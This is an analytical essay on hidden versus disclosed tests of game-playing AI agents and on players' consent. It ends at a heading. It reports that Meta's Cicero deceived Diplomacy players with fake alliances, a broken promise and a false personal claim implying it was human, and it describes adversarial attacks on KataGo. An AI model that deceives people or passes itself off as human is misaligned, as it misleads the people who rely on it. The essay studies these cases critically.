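The transcripts show that Cicero misled people, but a few selected examples cannot show how often it did so. Later writers have tended to leave out that qualification. For example, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a text on AI safety, repeats that Cicero "engaged in premeditated deception" by planning fake alliances.

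Diplomacy players accept that others may lie about their moves, but no rule of the game covers false claims about who is playing. Cicero's message about a girlfriend was such a claim, and it gave a player who did not know about the agent a false reason to think Cicero was human. Cicero probably wrote it because people in its training data often chatted about their lives. The team's list of blocked phrases was meant to catch such inventions.

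### The games in which players knew

The best evidence on how often Cicero misled people comes from *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024), a study of 24 games with more than 200 player-hours of human play. The researchers recruited people from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Before play, they told everyone that there would be a computer in the game, but not which powers it controlled. All participants consented and could withdraw at any time, and an ethics board approved the study.

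Each game had two to four people, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. Negotiation lasted ten minutes per turn, twice as long as in the league. Players entered their planned moves before talking. They marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral and each one they received as true or a lie, and they guessed which opponents were bots.

Copies of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but they held 99 of the 168 seats. If people and bots had been equally strong, the copies would have won about 14 games.

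In the message results below, each percentage for admitted lies is the study's count divided by the number of messages sent to that kind of recipient.

| | Person to person | Person to Cicero | Cicero to person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 2,276 | 5,151 | 6,960 |
| Sender marked it as a lie | 45 (2.0%) | 273 (5.3%) | Not applicable |
| Recipient thought it was a lie | 7.1% | Not applicable | 14.4% |
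| Software detected a broken commitment | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.76% |
| Attempts at persuasion that worked | 21.1% | 8.6% | 10.9% |

People thought Cicero lied twice as often as other people did. But they were bad at spotting lies, and caught only five of the lies that other people admitted telling. So their suspicions are better evidence of how Cicero came across than of what it did.

The software compared the moves that players promised with the moves they made, and by that measure Cicero broke its promises less often than people did. This weakly supports Meta. When experts checked a sample, only about half of the cases the software flagged were real, and it missed more than a quarter of the real ones. It also could not detect a false offer of an alliance, or a deception spread over a long conversation. Wongkamjan and colleagues describe a deception it missed, in which Germany agreed to keep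 a border free of troops and then moved in. That is very close to one of the cases Park and colleagues found, so Cicero's low rate does not refute their criticism.

*Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (Lee, 2024) reports that Jonathan May, a co-author of the study, said Cicero's messages were things Diplomacy players had said before and did not reflect what it was actually doing. On this view, Cicero's words were only loosely connected to its moves, so it was neither an honest partner nor a schemer. This explanation fits Cicero's promises about later turns, but it goes too far for the current turn, where the language model did work from the planner's moves.

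Players were also much better at recognizing Cicero than the league's record suggests. Their F-score (where 1 is perfect), which combines how many of the bots they found with how often they were right when they called a player a bot, rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero can no longer pass as human once people know that such agents may be present. But about two-thirds of each person's opponents were bots, so a player who marked all six as bots would have scored about 0.8. The rise during the game is therefore better evidence than the final score that people were learning to tell bots from humans.

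In 42 survey responses, 52% disagreed that they had enjoyed talking with the AIs and 14% agreed. This seems to conflict with Meta's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), which claimed that people "often favored working with" Cicero over other human participants. Both could be true, since the league players thought they were dealing with a person and had half as long to talk.

### How much the talking mattered

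Cicero may have owed most of its success to its moves rather than its messages. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games in which seven copies of Cicero played each other, and three of the seven could communicate. Sending useful information about moves instead of random messages added only about 0.2 supply centers to a copy's total, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centers.

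But copies of Cicero are poor stand-ins for people, who may refuse to help a player who writes nonsense. For more direct evidence from the league games, Brown and colleagues compared the orders Cicero actually gave with those it would have given at the start of each turn, before anyone had written to it. Talking raised the number of supported moves that it and another player successfully coordinated from about 2.1 to 2.6 per game. The human players managed 3.5, so Cicero still worked with people less closely than they worked with each other.

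### Language models and Diplomacy since Cicero

Researchers have since used Cicero to help human players. In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024), Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues had it suggest moves and messages to people in a dozen games, and found that the advice helped novices compete with experienced players. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) describes a method that uses Cicero's estimates of a position's value to flag offers that are too good to be true.

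Ordinary language models can now play the full game of Diplomacy, including the conversations between players, without special training. They do so with software that Duffy, Paech and colleagues wrote for *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025). A model with 24 billion parameters could reliably finish a match, and larger models played better.

There is less evidence on how such models deal with people. In *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), which studied a different game of conquest and negotiation, people kept 65.4% of their deals, while the AI agents used for comparison kept 70.2%. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) gave language models situations from recorded webDiplomacy games and compared the models' messages with what people had written. The models negotiated differently from people, but training them on human messages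 made their style more similar, which would presumably make a hidden agent harder to recognize.

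## Why hide the agent, and what do open tests lose?

Developers hide agents mainly because people who know they are playing a machine may look for tricks that only work on a program, team up against it or refuse to cooperate with it. The agent's score would then partly measure how people treat machines.

This argument is much stronger for games like Diplomacy than for two-player games such as Go or StarCraft II. In a two-player game, the opponent is already trying to win. Knowing that the other player is a machine may suggest a different strategy, but the opponent has no one to team up with and wasn't going to help the agent anyway. In Diplomacy, if the six people in a game agree to eliminate the agent first, it will probably lose however well it plays.

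Some players in Meta's earlier Diplomacy experiments, where players could not talk to each other, tried to find the agent so they could attack it. But Brown and colleagues report that these players often could not tell the agent from the humans, so some of the attacks may have hit the wrong player. The team doesn't report how many people tried this or how much it lowered the agent's score.

### Bots with true and false labels

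In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) measured how much a label alone changes what people do. They used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect, but in any single round each earns more by defecting.

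The researchers recruited 698 people in the US and Canada through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person played at least 50 rounds with another person or with a bot. The bot ran S++, an algorithm that can learn an effective strategy within a few rounds. The researchers told about half of the participants the truth about their partner and the rest the opposite:

| Actual partner | Told "human" | Told "bot" |
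|---|---|---|
| Human | 170 people | 180 people |
| Bot | 160 people | 188 people |

This design separates the effect of the partner's behavior from that of people's beliefs about the partner. People cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with humans, mainly because cooperation between humans declined over time while cooperation with bots held steady. But people cooperated about ten percentage points less with a partner they believed was a bot, whether or not it was one. Bots got more cooperation than real humans when people took them for humans, but correctly labeled bots got less and only caught up late in the game, after cooperation between humans had declined.

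The label had no significant effect in the first round. The effect appeared in the second and third rounds, whatever the partner had done before, and experience with a cooperative bot did not remove it. The researchers told another 190 people that they were playing a bot, but that people tend to do better if they treat the bot as a human. This advice made essentially no difference.

The label also changed how the bot played. S++ aims for a target payoff and lowers that target when it earns less. People defected more often against labeled bots, so those bots lowered their targets further, which made them less likely to try for mutual cooperation. A label can therefore affect the measurement by changing both what people do and how the agent responds.

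This experiment is good evidence for the blind tester's argument, since the researchers assigned the labels themselves and the same algorithm played under both. But it measured cooperation between strangers, not performance in a competitive game. The sessions took place between December 2017 and January 2018, before most people had any experience with capable chatbots, so the penalty may be different now. Everyone was also told, truthfully or not, whether their partner was a person or a bot, so the experiment does not show how people behave when they are told nothing or know only that their partner might be a bot.

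The result also gives a reason to test openly. A blind test of S++ would have shown that it was better than humans at getting people to cooperate. If a company then used it with an honest label, S++ would do worse than the test predicted. A blind test predicts how an agent performs when people don't know about it, so an open test is a better guide for an agent that will be labeled in use.

More than efficiency is at stake. Nature Middle East (2019) quoted the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, who hoped for "a right to know in most situations" and said that dealing with another person has benefits that are hard to quantify.

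### OpenAI Five Arena

In April 2019, OpenAI ran a large open test of OpenAI Five, its agent for Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Just after the agent beat the world champions, OG, 2–0, OpenAI (2019) announced Arena, a four-day event in which anyone could register to play against the agent or alongside it. OpenAI already knew that clever strategies could beat its earlier one-against-one bot, and it wanted to find out how vulnerable OpenAI Five was to them.

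The agent won 7,215 competitive games and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4%. Player.One reports that 30,937 people took part and that the agent won 459 games before its first loss. According to ONE Esports, it lost that game to Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand.

Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that a single team accounted for ten of the bot's 42 losses. Arena was open for 78 hours, enough for about 100 games of 45 minutes if a team never slept. At the average human win rate, a team would win fewer than one of those 100 games, so the ten wins were not luck.

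The wins may have come from skill, however. GamesBeat reports that 115 people beat the agent and that 63% of them were in Dota 2's highest tier. (Reports disagree about the number of winning teams. Player.One gives 22, which fits 115 people in teams of five. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* gives 42, probably by counting each game the agent lost as a different team.) But these players also had a chance to learn. OpenAI had switched off the agent's learning, so every team faced the same version, and WIN.gg reports that teams repeated whatever had worked. People played against it for two and a half hours on average, and one person played for nearly 30 hours.

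An agent that loses one game in 170 on average can still lose repeatedly to a particular team. Open play can reveal this weakness, but blind play mostly cannot. In the open games, people knew they were facing the same opponent each time, so they could try a plan, see how it failed and adjust it.

People were also willing to cooperate with a labeled agent. They played 35,466 cooperative games, nearly five times the number of competitive ones. One player, Sheever, said a character controlled by the agent had sacrificed itself for hers, and that she didn't often get that kind of trust from human teammates. These players had signed up because they wanted to play with the agent, so their games don't refute the prisoner's dilemma result, but they show that a label doesn't always put people off.

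The agent's 99.4% win rate in Arena depends heavily on who played and what they were trying to do, so it does not measure the agent's strength among ordinary players. People chose to take part, formed their own teams and may have tried experiments they would not risk in a ranked match. The agent also played a restricted version of Dota 2 with 17 characters.

### Suphx on Tenhou

Microsoft tested its mahjong program, Suphx, in a partly open setting. In Japanese mahjong, four players draw and discard tiles to complete a winning hand without seeing each other's tiles. Suphx played on Tenhou, a Japanese site with more than 300,000 members. According to Synced (2019), the games took place between March and June 2019.

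According to *Mastering Mahjong with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the 2020 paper on *Suphx*, Tenhou's expert room admits AIs and people ranked 4 dan or higher, while its phoenix room admits only human players, who must be ranked 7 dan or higher. Anyone who knew the expert room's rules therefore knew they might face an AI there. The paper's account of the test does not mention telling opponents in each game that they were playing Suphx, although it does say that top players recognized its style.

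Suphx played 5,760 games and reached 10 dan, a rank that Microsoft says only about 180 people had ever reached. Ranks go up and down, so the paper also calculated a "stable rank", an estimate of long-run strength:

| Player | Games in the expert room | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| Bakuuchi (earlier AI) | 30,516 | 6.59 |
| NAGA (earlier AI) | 9,649 | 6.64 |
| People who had reached 10 dan, combined | 8,031 | 7.46 |
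| Suphx | 5,760 | 8.74 |

The comparison with people is imperfect because the best players spent most of their time in the phoenix room, which has different scoring rules. Microsoft could not test Suphx there because it followed the site's rules on AIs.

But in the expert room, Microsoft could play thousands of games, which it needed because mahjong involves so much luck. Suphx finished last in 18.7% of its games, compared with 20.5% for the top humans. The 1.8-point difference is about 2.6 times its standard error, so it is probably real. Over 30 games, the standard error of Suphx's figure alone would have been about seven points.

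Even an openly acknowledged test can leave people with a false idea of their part in it. The paper on Suphx reports that the program first learned from records of human games and then trained on about 2.5 million games of self-play. Its online games were an evaluation, and Microsoft left out of the online version a feature that would have adjusted its strategy to each hand. But Microsoft's *More than a game* describes Suphx going from novice to expert by playing thousands of people on Tenhou. An opponent who read only that article would have believed that the program was learning from them.

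### What a blind test leaves unmeasured

A ladder result is an average over the opponents whom the matchmaker happens to assign. If $p_j$ is the chance of meeting an opponent who plays strategy $\sigma_j$, and $u(\pi, \sigma_j)$ is the expected result for an agent with strategy $\pi$, a ladder estimates

$$\sum_j p_j\, u(\pi, \sigma_j)$$

Exploitability is about the worst case. In a two-player game it is

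$$\max_{\sigma} u(\sigma, \pi) - v$$

where $u(\sigma, \pi)$ is the opponent's expected result against the agent and $v$ is the result the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly.

In rock-paper-scissors, an agent can rise on the ladder and still be as exploitable as possible. Suppose that 40% of opponents play scissors, 30% play rock and 30% play paper, and that a win counts 1 and a loss −1. An agent that always plays rock averages 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, so it rises. But an opponent who has noticed the pattern can play paper and win every time.

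A blind test makes it hard for anyone to notice patterns in the agent's play, because opponents do not know that they have met it before. Switching accounts, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar, makes it harder still. This helps the developer measure how the agent performs against people playing as they normally would, but it also prevents people from studying the agent and finding its weaknesses.

A Go program with an excellent record can still have a serious weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network to see how it would respond, but could not read its parameters.

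The first adversary won 99.9% of its games by getting KataGo to pass too early, but this worked only when KataGo searched ahead little or not at all. The researchers blocked this tactic and trained another adversary, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

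This adversary won more than 97% of its games when KataGo was set to play well above human strength. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer. Yet it was a poor Go player and lost to human amateurs. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the trick by studying the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games on the public server KGS. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost guarantee a win for a human professional. A Go program with such a flaw could well have won all 60 of the games AlphaGo Master played against professionals, as long as they did not know about the flaw.

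But openness alone did not expose KataGo's weaknesses. The program came out in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it knowing it was an AI. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before a program trained specifically to beat KataGo found them. OpenAI Five's record of only 42 losses in four days of Arena is therefore weak evidence that it had no similar flaw.

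Repairing KataGo has been difficult. Its developer added ring positions to its training, which stopped the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defenses:

- **Training on ring positions.** A new version of the attack won 56% of games against KataGo's May 2024 network, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. A different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, won 91% against the December 2023 network with less searching.
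- **Nine rounds of attack and defense.** The final defender beat all the earlier adversaries, but a new one won 81% of games against it using less than 5% of the defender's training computation. This attack was less effective when the defender searched further ahead.
- **A different kind of neural network.** This program was also vulnerable to ring attacks.

These defenses made some attacks less reliable or made them require more computing power, and KataGo networks released since May 2024 may be harder to beat. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still uses the original attack as its example of a leading Go program's weakness. It also describes MADRID, a method that doesn't need to train an opponent to look for situations in which an agent fails.

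Wang and colleagues suggest that training against a population of opponents, as in AlphaStar's league, may produce more robust agents than plain self-play. AlphaStar's ladder results cannot confirm this, because most of its opponents had no chance to study it.

A developer can run both kinds of test. Gray, Lerer and colleagues ran both on SearchBot, an earlier agent from what is now Meta (*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, 2020). SearchBot first played 116 anonymous games on webDiplomacy without talking. Its average score was 26.6%, compared with 14.3% for an average player, and it ranked 17th of 901.

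The researchers also invited the top two finishers from the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to look for weaknesses. In each game, one expert played against six copies of the same bot. In 35 games against each bot, the experts' average score was 39.1% against an older bot, 22.5% against a version of SearchBot that did not plan ahead, and 5.7% against SearchBot itself. SearchBot was too slow to train an adversary against, so the researchers trained one against a faster, weaker imitation. The adversary scored at least 42% against the imitation. SearchBot itself is almost certainly harder to exploit, but it could still have a weakness that the experts missed and a trained program could find.

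Gray and colleagues also explain why exploitability matters even to someone who only cares about results against ordinary players. People may copy a strong agent's style, and others will then look for ways to beat that style. An agent that does well at first may therefore do badly once players have adapted.

### What 30 games can show

An agent that wins 18 of 30 games, as two of AlphaStar's final agents did, has a win rate of 60%. How close is this to the rate it would have over thousands of similar games? One standard way to calculate a 95% confidence interval, due to the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

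$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed win rate (0.6), $n$ is the number of games (30) and $z$ is 1.96. The result is about 42% to 75%.

This range includes 50%, so 18 wins do not establish that the agent was better than the people it played. On StarCraft II's rating scale, if all the opponents had the same rating, the range corresponds to an agent rating between about 110 points below theirs and 390 points above it. Because those opponents were near the top of the ladder, the result still supports the claim that AlphaStar was far better than most players, but it does not rank AlphaStar precisely among the best.

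A 30-game test is a weak basis for insisting on secrecy. Hiding the agent removes a possible bias, but a test that short could not detect a shift of five or ten points in the win rate from disclosure. Narrowing the confidence interval for the win rate to about five points on either side would take roughly 370 games. More games reduce random error but not bias, so hiding the agent matters most in long tests, which are also the hardest to keep secret. DeepMind's mid-training AlphaStar agents, for example, lost their anonymity after 50 games.

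### Designs between secrecy and full disclosure

The designs below measure different things, and some can be combined.

| Design | What it measures | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Secret agent, no notice | Ordinary play, while the secret lasts | Nobody agrees to take part; little chance to find weaknesses |
| Opt-in pool | Nearly ordinary play among people who agreed | Volunteers may differ from other players; the game's operator has to help |
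| Random mixing, with players told that an agent is present | Play by people who do not know which player is the agent | Players may hunt for it and attack the wrong person |
| Disclosure after each match | Ordinary play in a first meeting | Players learn the agent's habits, so the developer needs new opponents |
| Asking players to guess | Whether the agent passes as human, and whether suspicion affects results | The question itself makes people look for an agent |
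| Full disclosure with repeated games | How well the agent holds up against people who study it | Little information about ordinary play |

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues point out that a bot cannot ask its partner for permission to pass as a human, because asking would reveal that it is a bot. People have to agree in advance, and an opt-in pool lets them do so. This probably makes the test only slightly less accurate when the agent appears rarely, as AlphaStar did, because players who will almost certainly meet a human have little reason to play differently.

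Random mixing gives people more reason to be suspicious. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, ran 200 games for 62 people, with no talking allowed. They told the players that every game had one agent and six humans, but not which player was the agent. They paid people by the hour, not by results, to discourage collusion. Their two new agents, both called Diplodocus, had average scores of 27% and 26%, the highest of any participants who played more than two games. Each agent played 50 games, and the team acknowledges that the margins of error are too wide to show that either was better than the best humans.

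The team also hid the agents' identities from three expert judges who reviewed the games. All three chose a Diplodocus agent as the strongest, and all three chose one as the agent they would most like to cooperate with. Judges can therefore assess an agent's moves without prejudice even if its opponents knew about it, but this does not undo any effect that knowledge had on the games.

Mixing works less well once people learn what to look for. Wongkamjan and colleagues found that, in the games with Cicero where players knew bots were present, people who had played with it before were better at identifying it than first-time players. Asking players to guess who the agent is would at least show a developer when they can recognize it. Waiting until a player's last game to ask would avoid prompting them to look for the agent while they play.

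Full disclosure weakens a test least in two-player games, where nobody can gang up on the agent. For *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), the developers told top players of a two-player version of Diplomacy about the bot and invited each to play ten games against it. Five accepted, including the top-ranked player on webDiplomacy, and none won more often than they lost. None played enough games for an individual result to be statistically significant, but all five were strong players who could practice against the bot as often as they liked beforehand.

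A developer could also measure the effect of disclosure directly. Within an opt-in pool, the matchmaking system could label the agent as an AI for a random half of its opponents and say nothing to the rest, so no one would be told anything false. The difference between the two groups' results would show how much the label matters in that game.

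## Did the players consent?

In the hidden tests, only AlphaStar's opponents are known to have had a chance to agree before they played. Whether their agreement was good enough, and whether the other players should have had the same chance, depends on what consent requires. The Common Rule, the US government's policy on research with human subjects, is a useful standard because it specifically addresses deception and mentions online games, though it probably did not legally bind DeepMind or Meta. The current version took effect in 2018, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) still treated it as current in April 2026, but noted that advances in AI had helped raise new questions about how well it protects people in health research.

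### What informed consent requires

Under the US Common Rule, researchers normally need informed consent before they involve anyone in a study (Department of Health and Human Services, *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text*, 2018). They must tell people what a reasonable person would want to know before deciding, including the purpose of the research, what will happen, how long it will take, any foreseeable risks, how confidential the records will be and whom to contact with questions.

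Researchers asking for consent must use language people can understand and begin with the facts that matter most to the decision. They must give people enough time to think, without pressure, and let them stop at any time without penalty. They may not ask people to sign away legal rights.

An agreement can meet some of these requirements and fail others. A player who clicks "accept" under thirty pages of terms has chosen freely but probably doesn't know what they agreed to. Another player may fully understand the notice but have little choice, because the only way to avoid the research is to give up the game.

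### When researchers may hide something

The Common Rule gives researchers two main ways to hide part of a study from participants. One is an exemption for "benign behavioral interventions". These must be brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to have lasting bad effects, and the researcher must have no reason to expect people to find them offensive or embarrassing. The regulation lists playing an online game as one example. An exempt study does not need full review by an institutional review board (IRB), the committee that approves an institution's research on people.

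The exemption covers only adults who agree beforehand to take part and to have their data collected. If the researchers deceive participants about the study's nature or purpose, the exemption applies only when the participants were told beforehand that they would be unaware of it or misled about it, and agreed to that. This is called authorized deception.

HHS (2017) published guidance from an advisory committee that includes some examples. In one, a restaurant asks customers who call for a reservation to join a study with a survey after the meal, and tells them that it will reveal some aspects only at the end. The researchers then vary whether customers see a suggested service charge. This study qualifies, but filming pedestrians while secretly changing the timing of a Walk signal does not, unless the pedestrians agreed in advance. A person who meets a hidden agent on a ladder without notice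 is in much the same position as those pedestrians.

However, agreeing to deception is not always enough. In another of the committee's examples, students know that researchers are not telling them everything about a study, which turns out to involve a simulated dating app where every student gets rejected. The committee concluded that this study would not qualify because many students would probably feel humiliated.

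The agreement can be informal. The committee accepts that people may have agreed if they know a computer task will collect research data and choose to do it anyway. But it interprets "brief" in the exemption as a few minutes to a few hours, all on one day. A StarCraft II match easily fits that limit, as does one of Cicero's two-hour games. The two people who played 11 games with Cicero over eight weeks would be hard to fit under the exemption even if they had agreed.

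The other way is a waiver of consent. An IRB can grant one if it finds and documents that:

- The research involves no more than minimal risk, meaning no more than people ordinarily meet in daily life or routine examinations.
- The researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver.
- If they use identifiable information, they could not practicably do the research without it.
- The waiver will not harm the participants' rights and welfare.
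- Whenever appropriate, participants will receive further relevant information afterwards.

Some waivers of consent require debriefing, but debriefing alone does not replace consent. An institutional review board (IRB) also has to decide whether to waive consent before the study starts. A developer who hides an agent and reveals it afterwards has debriefed the players, but nobody independent has agreed that consent was unnecessary.

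Most disagreement about blind tests would be over what is practicable. Telling players during each match would defeat the purpose, but asking them weeks beforehand whether they would accept an occasional hidden agent might not. If an opt-in pool works, researchers can do the study without a waiver of consent. AlphaStar's test is good evidence that such a pool can work on a large ladder.

### Is a benchmark match research on people?

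These rules only matter if the players are human subjects, and a developer could reasonably argue that they are not. The Common Rule defines a human subject as a living person "about whom" an investigator obtains information, and the developer is using the players to measure the agent. The main results of DeepMind's ladder tests, for example, were ratings and rankings for its own programs. The game would also have recorded the moves and results anyway.

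On the other side, the definition covers anyone about whom a researcher obtains information through intervention or interaction and then uses, studies or analyzes it. Intervention includes changing a person's environment for research purposes, and replacing a human opponent with an agent seems to fit. The definition makes no exception for research that is mainly about something else, such as the agent's performance, and a match result is information about both players. Information from an intervention or interaction counts even if it identifies no one, so removing names does not settle the question.

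A test must also count as research, which the Common Rule defines as a systematic investigation, including testing and evaluation, designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. AlphaStar's and Cicero's tests were for scientific papers, so they would probably qualify. AlphaGo's online games are a less clear case, because DeepMind described them as a check on a prototype.

Whether the opponents count as human subjects probably depends on what the developer does with the games. If it records only wins and losses, the case is fairly weak. The case is stronger for DeepNash, because DeepMind analyzed how particular opponents reacted to the agent's bluffs. TavernAgent's developers went further and adjusted their simulated opponents to resemble the people the agent had played against.

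Cicero's players were human subjects on any sensible reading, because what they believed about the agent was one of the things Meta was testing.

Even players who do not count as research subjects spend time on someone else's test and may lose rating points. That is a reason to ask them first, though a weaker one than the reasons for protecting research subjects.

### Who has to follow these rules

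The Common Rule applies to research that a US federal department or agency conducts, supports or regulates. A university team with a federal grant for its study has to follow it, but a company testing its own program with its own money generally does not. DeepMind is also based in London, and US rules apply to research abroad only when a US agency is involved.

How much oversight a test gets can depend more on who runs it than on what happens to the players. When researchers openly tested Cicero in 2024, an ethics board approved the study. In the ethics section of their paper on the hidden games of 2022, Brown and colleagues discuss privacy, offensive language, manipulation and the decision not to disclose the agent, but do not mention review by an ethics board.

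The Petrie-Flom Center's *Informed consent in social media research* (2014) explains that companies' routine experiments on users, such as Google's test of 41 shades of blue, usually fall outside the Common Rule because they are not meant to produce general knowledge. This creates a bad incentive, because a company that hides an agent invites questions about ethics if it publishes the results and mostly avoids them if it tells nobody.

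### Facebook's emotion study

Facebook faced these questions in 2014. For one week in January 2012, the company had changed which posts some users saw in their news feeds, according to Discover's *Facebook experiments on users faces blowback*. Skepchick's *Facebook's Unethical Research Project* puts the number of people at 689,000. Some saw fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones. The first group then wrote slightly more negatively, and the second slightly more positively. Adam Kramer of Facebook published the results with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in June 2014.

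Nobody had asked the users for consent, but the paper argued that they gave informed consent when they accepted Facebook's Data Use Policy on opening their accounts. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, a textbook account of the study, names two main objections: users had agreed to nothing beyond the standard terms of service, and no outside body had meaningfully reviewed the ethics.

Cornell University's IRB had decided that the project was outside its remit because Facebook ran the experiment for internal purposes. That is a reasonable way to treat researchers who only receive existing data. But the paper credited all three authors with designing the research, as a commenter pointed out at Retraction Watch, a news site about problems in scientific publishing. If the academics helped plan the experiment, it is hard to see why their university should treat the results as somebody else's data.

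PNAS published an expression of concern in July 2014, which Retraction Watch reproduced in full. The journal's policy was to follow the Common Rule, but it accepted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to, and that the rule did not prevent the authors from using the data. It was still concerned that Facebook's practices "were not fully consistent" with informed consent and the chance to opt out. The journal did not retract the paper in that notice.

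Facebook and the lead author both apologized. *Unexpected expectations* (Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler, 2019) reports that one of the study's researchers received hundreds of worried emails and that the backlash surprised the researchers, the journal and the company. Their surprise is a reason to be cautious when developers judge that players won't mind.

### Can a platform consent for its players?

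Facebook's Data Use Policy was a poor substitute for consent. Skepchick quotes a passage that lists "research" among the company's internal operations, along with troubleshooting and testing. A user who read it would have learned nothing about the study's purpose or risks, and could refuse only by leaving Facebook. It is unclear whether the policy in force in January 2012 mentioned research.

If a game's terms of service mention only that the company may carry out research, players who accept them have not been told that an opponent might be an AI agent. A clause that mentioned hidden agents would be better, but players would still have little choice if they had to accept it to play. It is much better to ask players separately and let those who decline keep playing.

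The owner of a game platform can give a developer access to its servers and decide which accounts may play, but cannot consent to research on behalf of the adults who use it. Under the Common Rule, only a legally authorized representative can consent for someone else. This normally means a person whom the law allows to make such decisions for them, and owning a game site does not give anyone that authority.

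Game owners still matter because they can ask players to opt in, stop a test that goes wrong and contact players afterwards. DeepMind needed Blizzard to put the opt-in question on every StarCraft II player's screen.

### The four laboratory tests

The judgments below use the Common Rule as an ethical standard, whether or not it legally applied.

| Test | Before play | Afterwards | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
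| AlphaStar | Players opted in, knowing that matches would be blind and would affect their ratings | DeepMind published the replays | Close to authorized deception, if the players were adults |
| Cicero | A general site notice mentioned AI research and bots in some game modes | Meta told all participants and asked for consent to publish their conversations | No consent to play; the test would have needed a waiver |
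| DeepNash | The site's owner gave permission; the main paper describes no notice to players | DeepMind published a paper | No evidence of consent |
| AlphaGo | DeepMind made no general announcement | DeepMind's chief executive announced it on the day the games ended | No consent to the test, though opponents chose to play the account |

Players who opted in to matches against AlphaStar gave valid consent in most respects. Blizzard's notice covered most of what a reasonable person would want to know, and mainly left out which matches involved the agent. Players therefore knew the nature and purpose of the research, so it is debatable whether this was deception in the Common Rule's sense, and if it was, they had authorized it.

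Players could refuse, and at least some considered the choice seriously, but not everyone understood what they were being offered. In the forum thread *You can now play StarCraft 2 against DeepMind*, a player who saw the pop-up read the linked privacy policy before deciding. According to the passage the player quoted, DeepMind would remove usernames, user IDs and chat from the replays it saved, but some people might still be identifiable. The player planned to opt out "out of spite". Another person thought DeepMind would use the games to teach its AI, though Blizzard had expressly denied this in its notice.

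The consent process had two other weaknesses. Blizzard did not tell players how strong the agents were, which a reasonable person worried about their rating might have wanted to know. And although players could opt out of future matches at any time, the notice offered no way to leave a match against AlphaStar without taking the loss. DeepMind could have fixed this by having Blizzard cancel the rating change for anyone who left, but players might then have noticed which matches were against AlphaStar.

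League players did not agree to Meta's test of Cicero, because Meta's general notice did not tell them that they might negotiate with an undisclosed agent. Without their agreement, the exemption for benign interventions would not apply, and Meta would have needed a waiver.

Parts of the case for waiving consent are good. The games were short and carried little obvious risk, and the interface connecting Cicero to the site removed personal details from incoming messages. Meta debriefed everyone, following the example of an earlier study of persuasive chatbots.

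It is hard to say whether Meta could practicably have asked for consent. AlphaStar appeared rarely on a huge ladder, but Cicero played often in a small league, so inviting players to opt in just before the league would have made many of them suspicious. Months earlier, though, webDiplomacy could have asked its members whether they would accept unannounced agents in some future games where players could message each other. Some would still have been suspicious, and the pool might have been too small. An independent board should have weighed these problems, because a team that wants a clean result is a poor judge of whether asking people is impractical.

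The site owner's permission allowed DeepMind to test DeepNash there, but it did not establish that the players consented. The main text of the DeepNash paper gives no sign that DeepMind contacted the opponents, even afterwards, so the test appears to fall short of Cicero's. DeepMind could have messaged each opponent, since there were only 50 matches.

The professionals chose to play AlphaGo's account, and many probably wanted to face a strong program. IBTimes' *AlphaGo, AI Designed To Play Board Game Go* describes the reaction as generally positive and quotes a user who thanked DeepMind for granting a wish the community had held for nine months.

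But this happened afterwards, and most of the fans who were pleased were not the people who had lost. The opponents also risked more than anonymous players would, because many were well-known professionals losing in public. One way to meet the exemption's privacy condition is to show that disclosing the results would not damage anyone's reputation. Losing to Master probably did little lasting damage, since it beat everyone, but DeepMind could not have been sure of that when it started. Professionals were so keen to play AlphaGo that DeepMind could almost certainly have found enough who would agree in advance to play it without being told when.

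### Minors and bystanders

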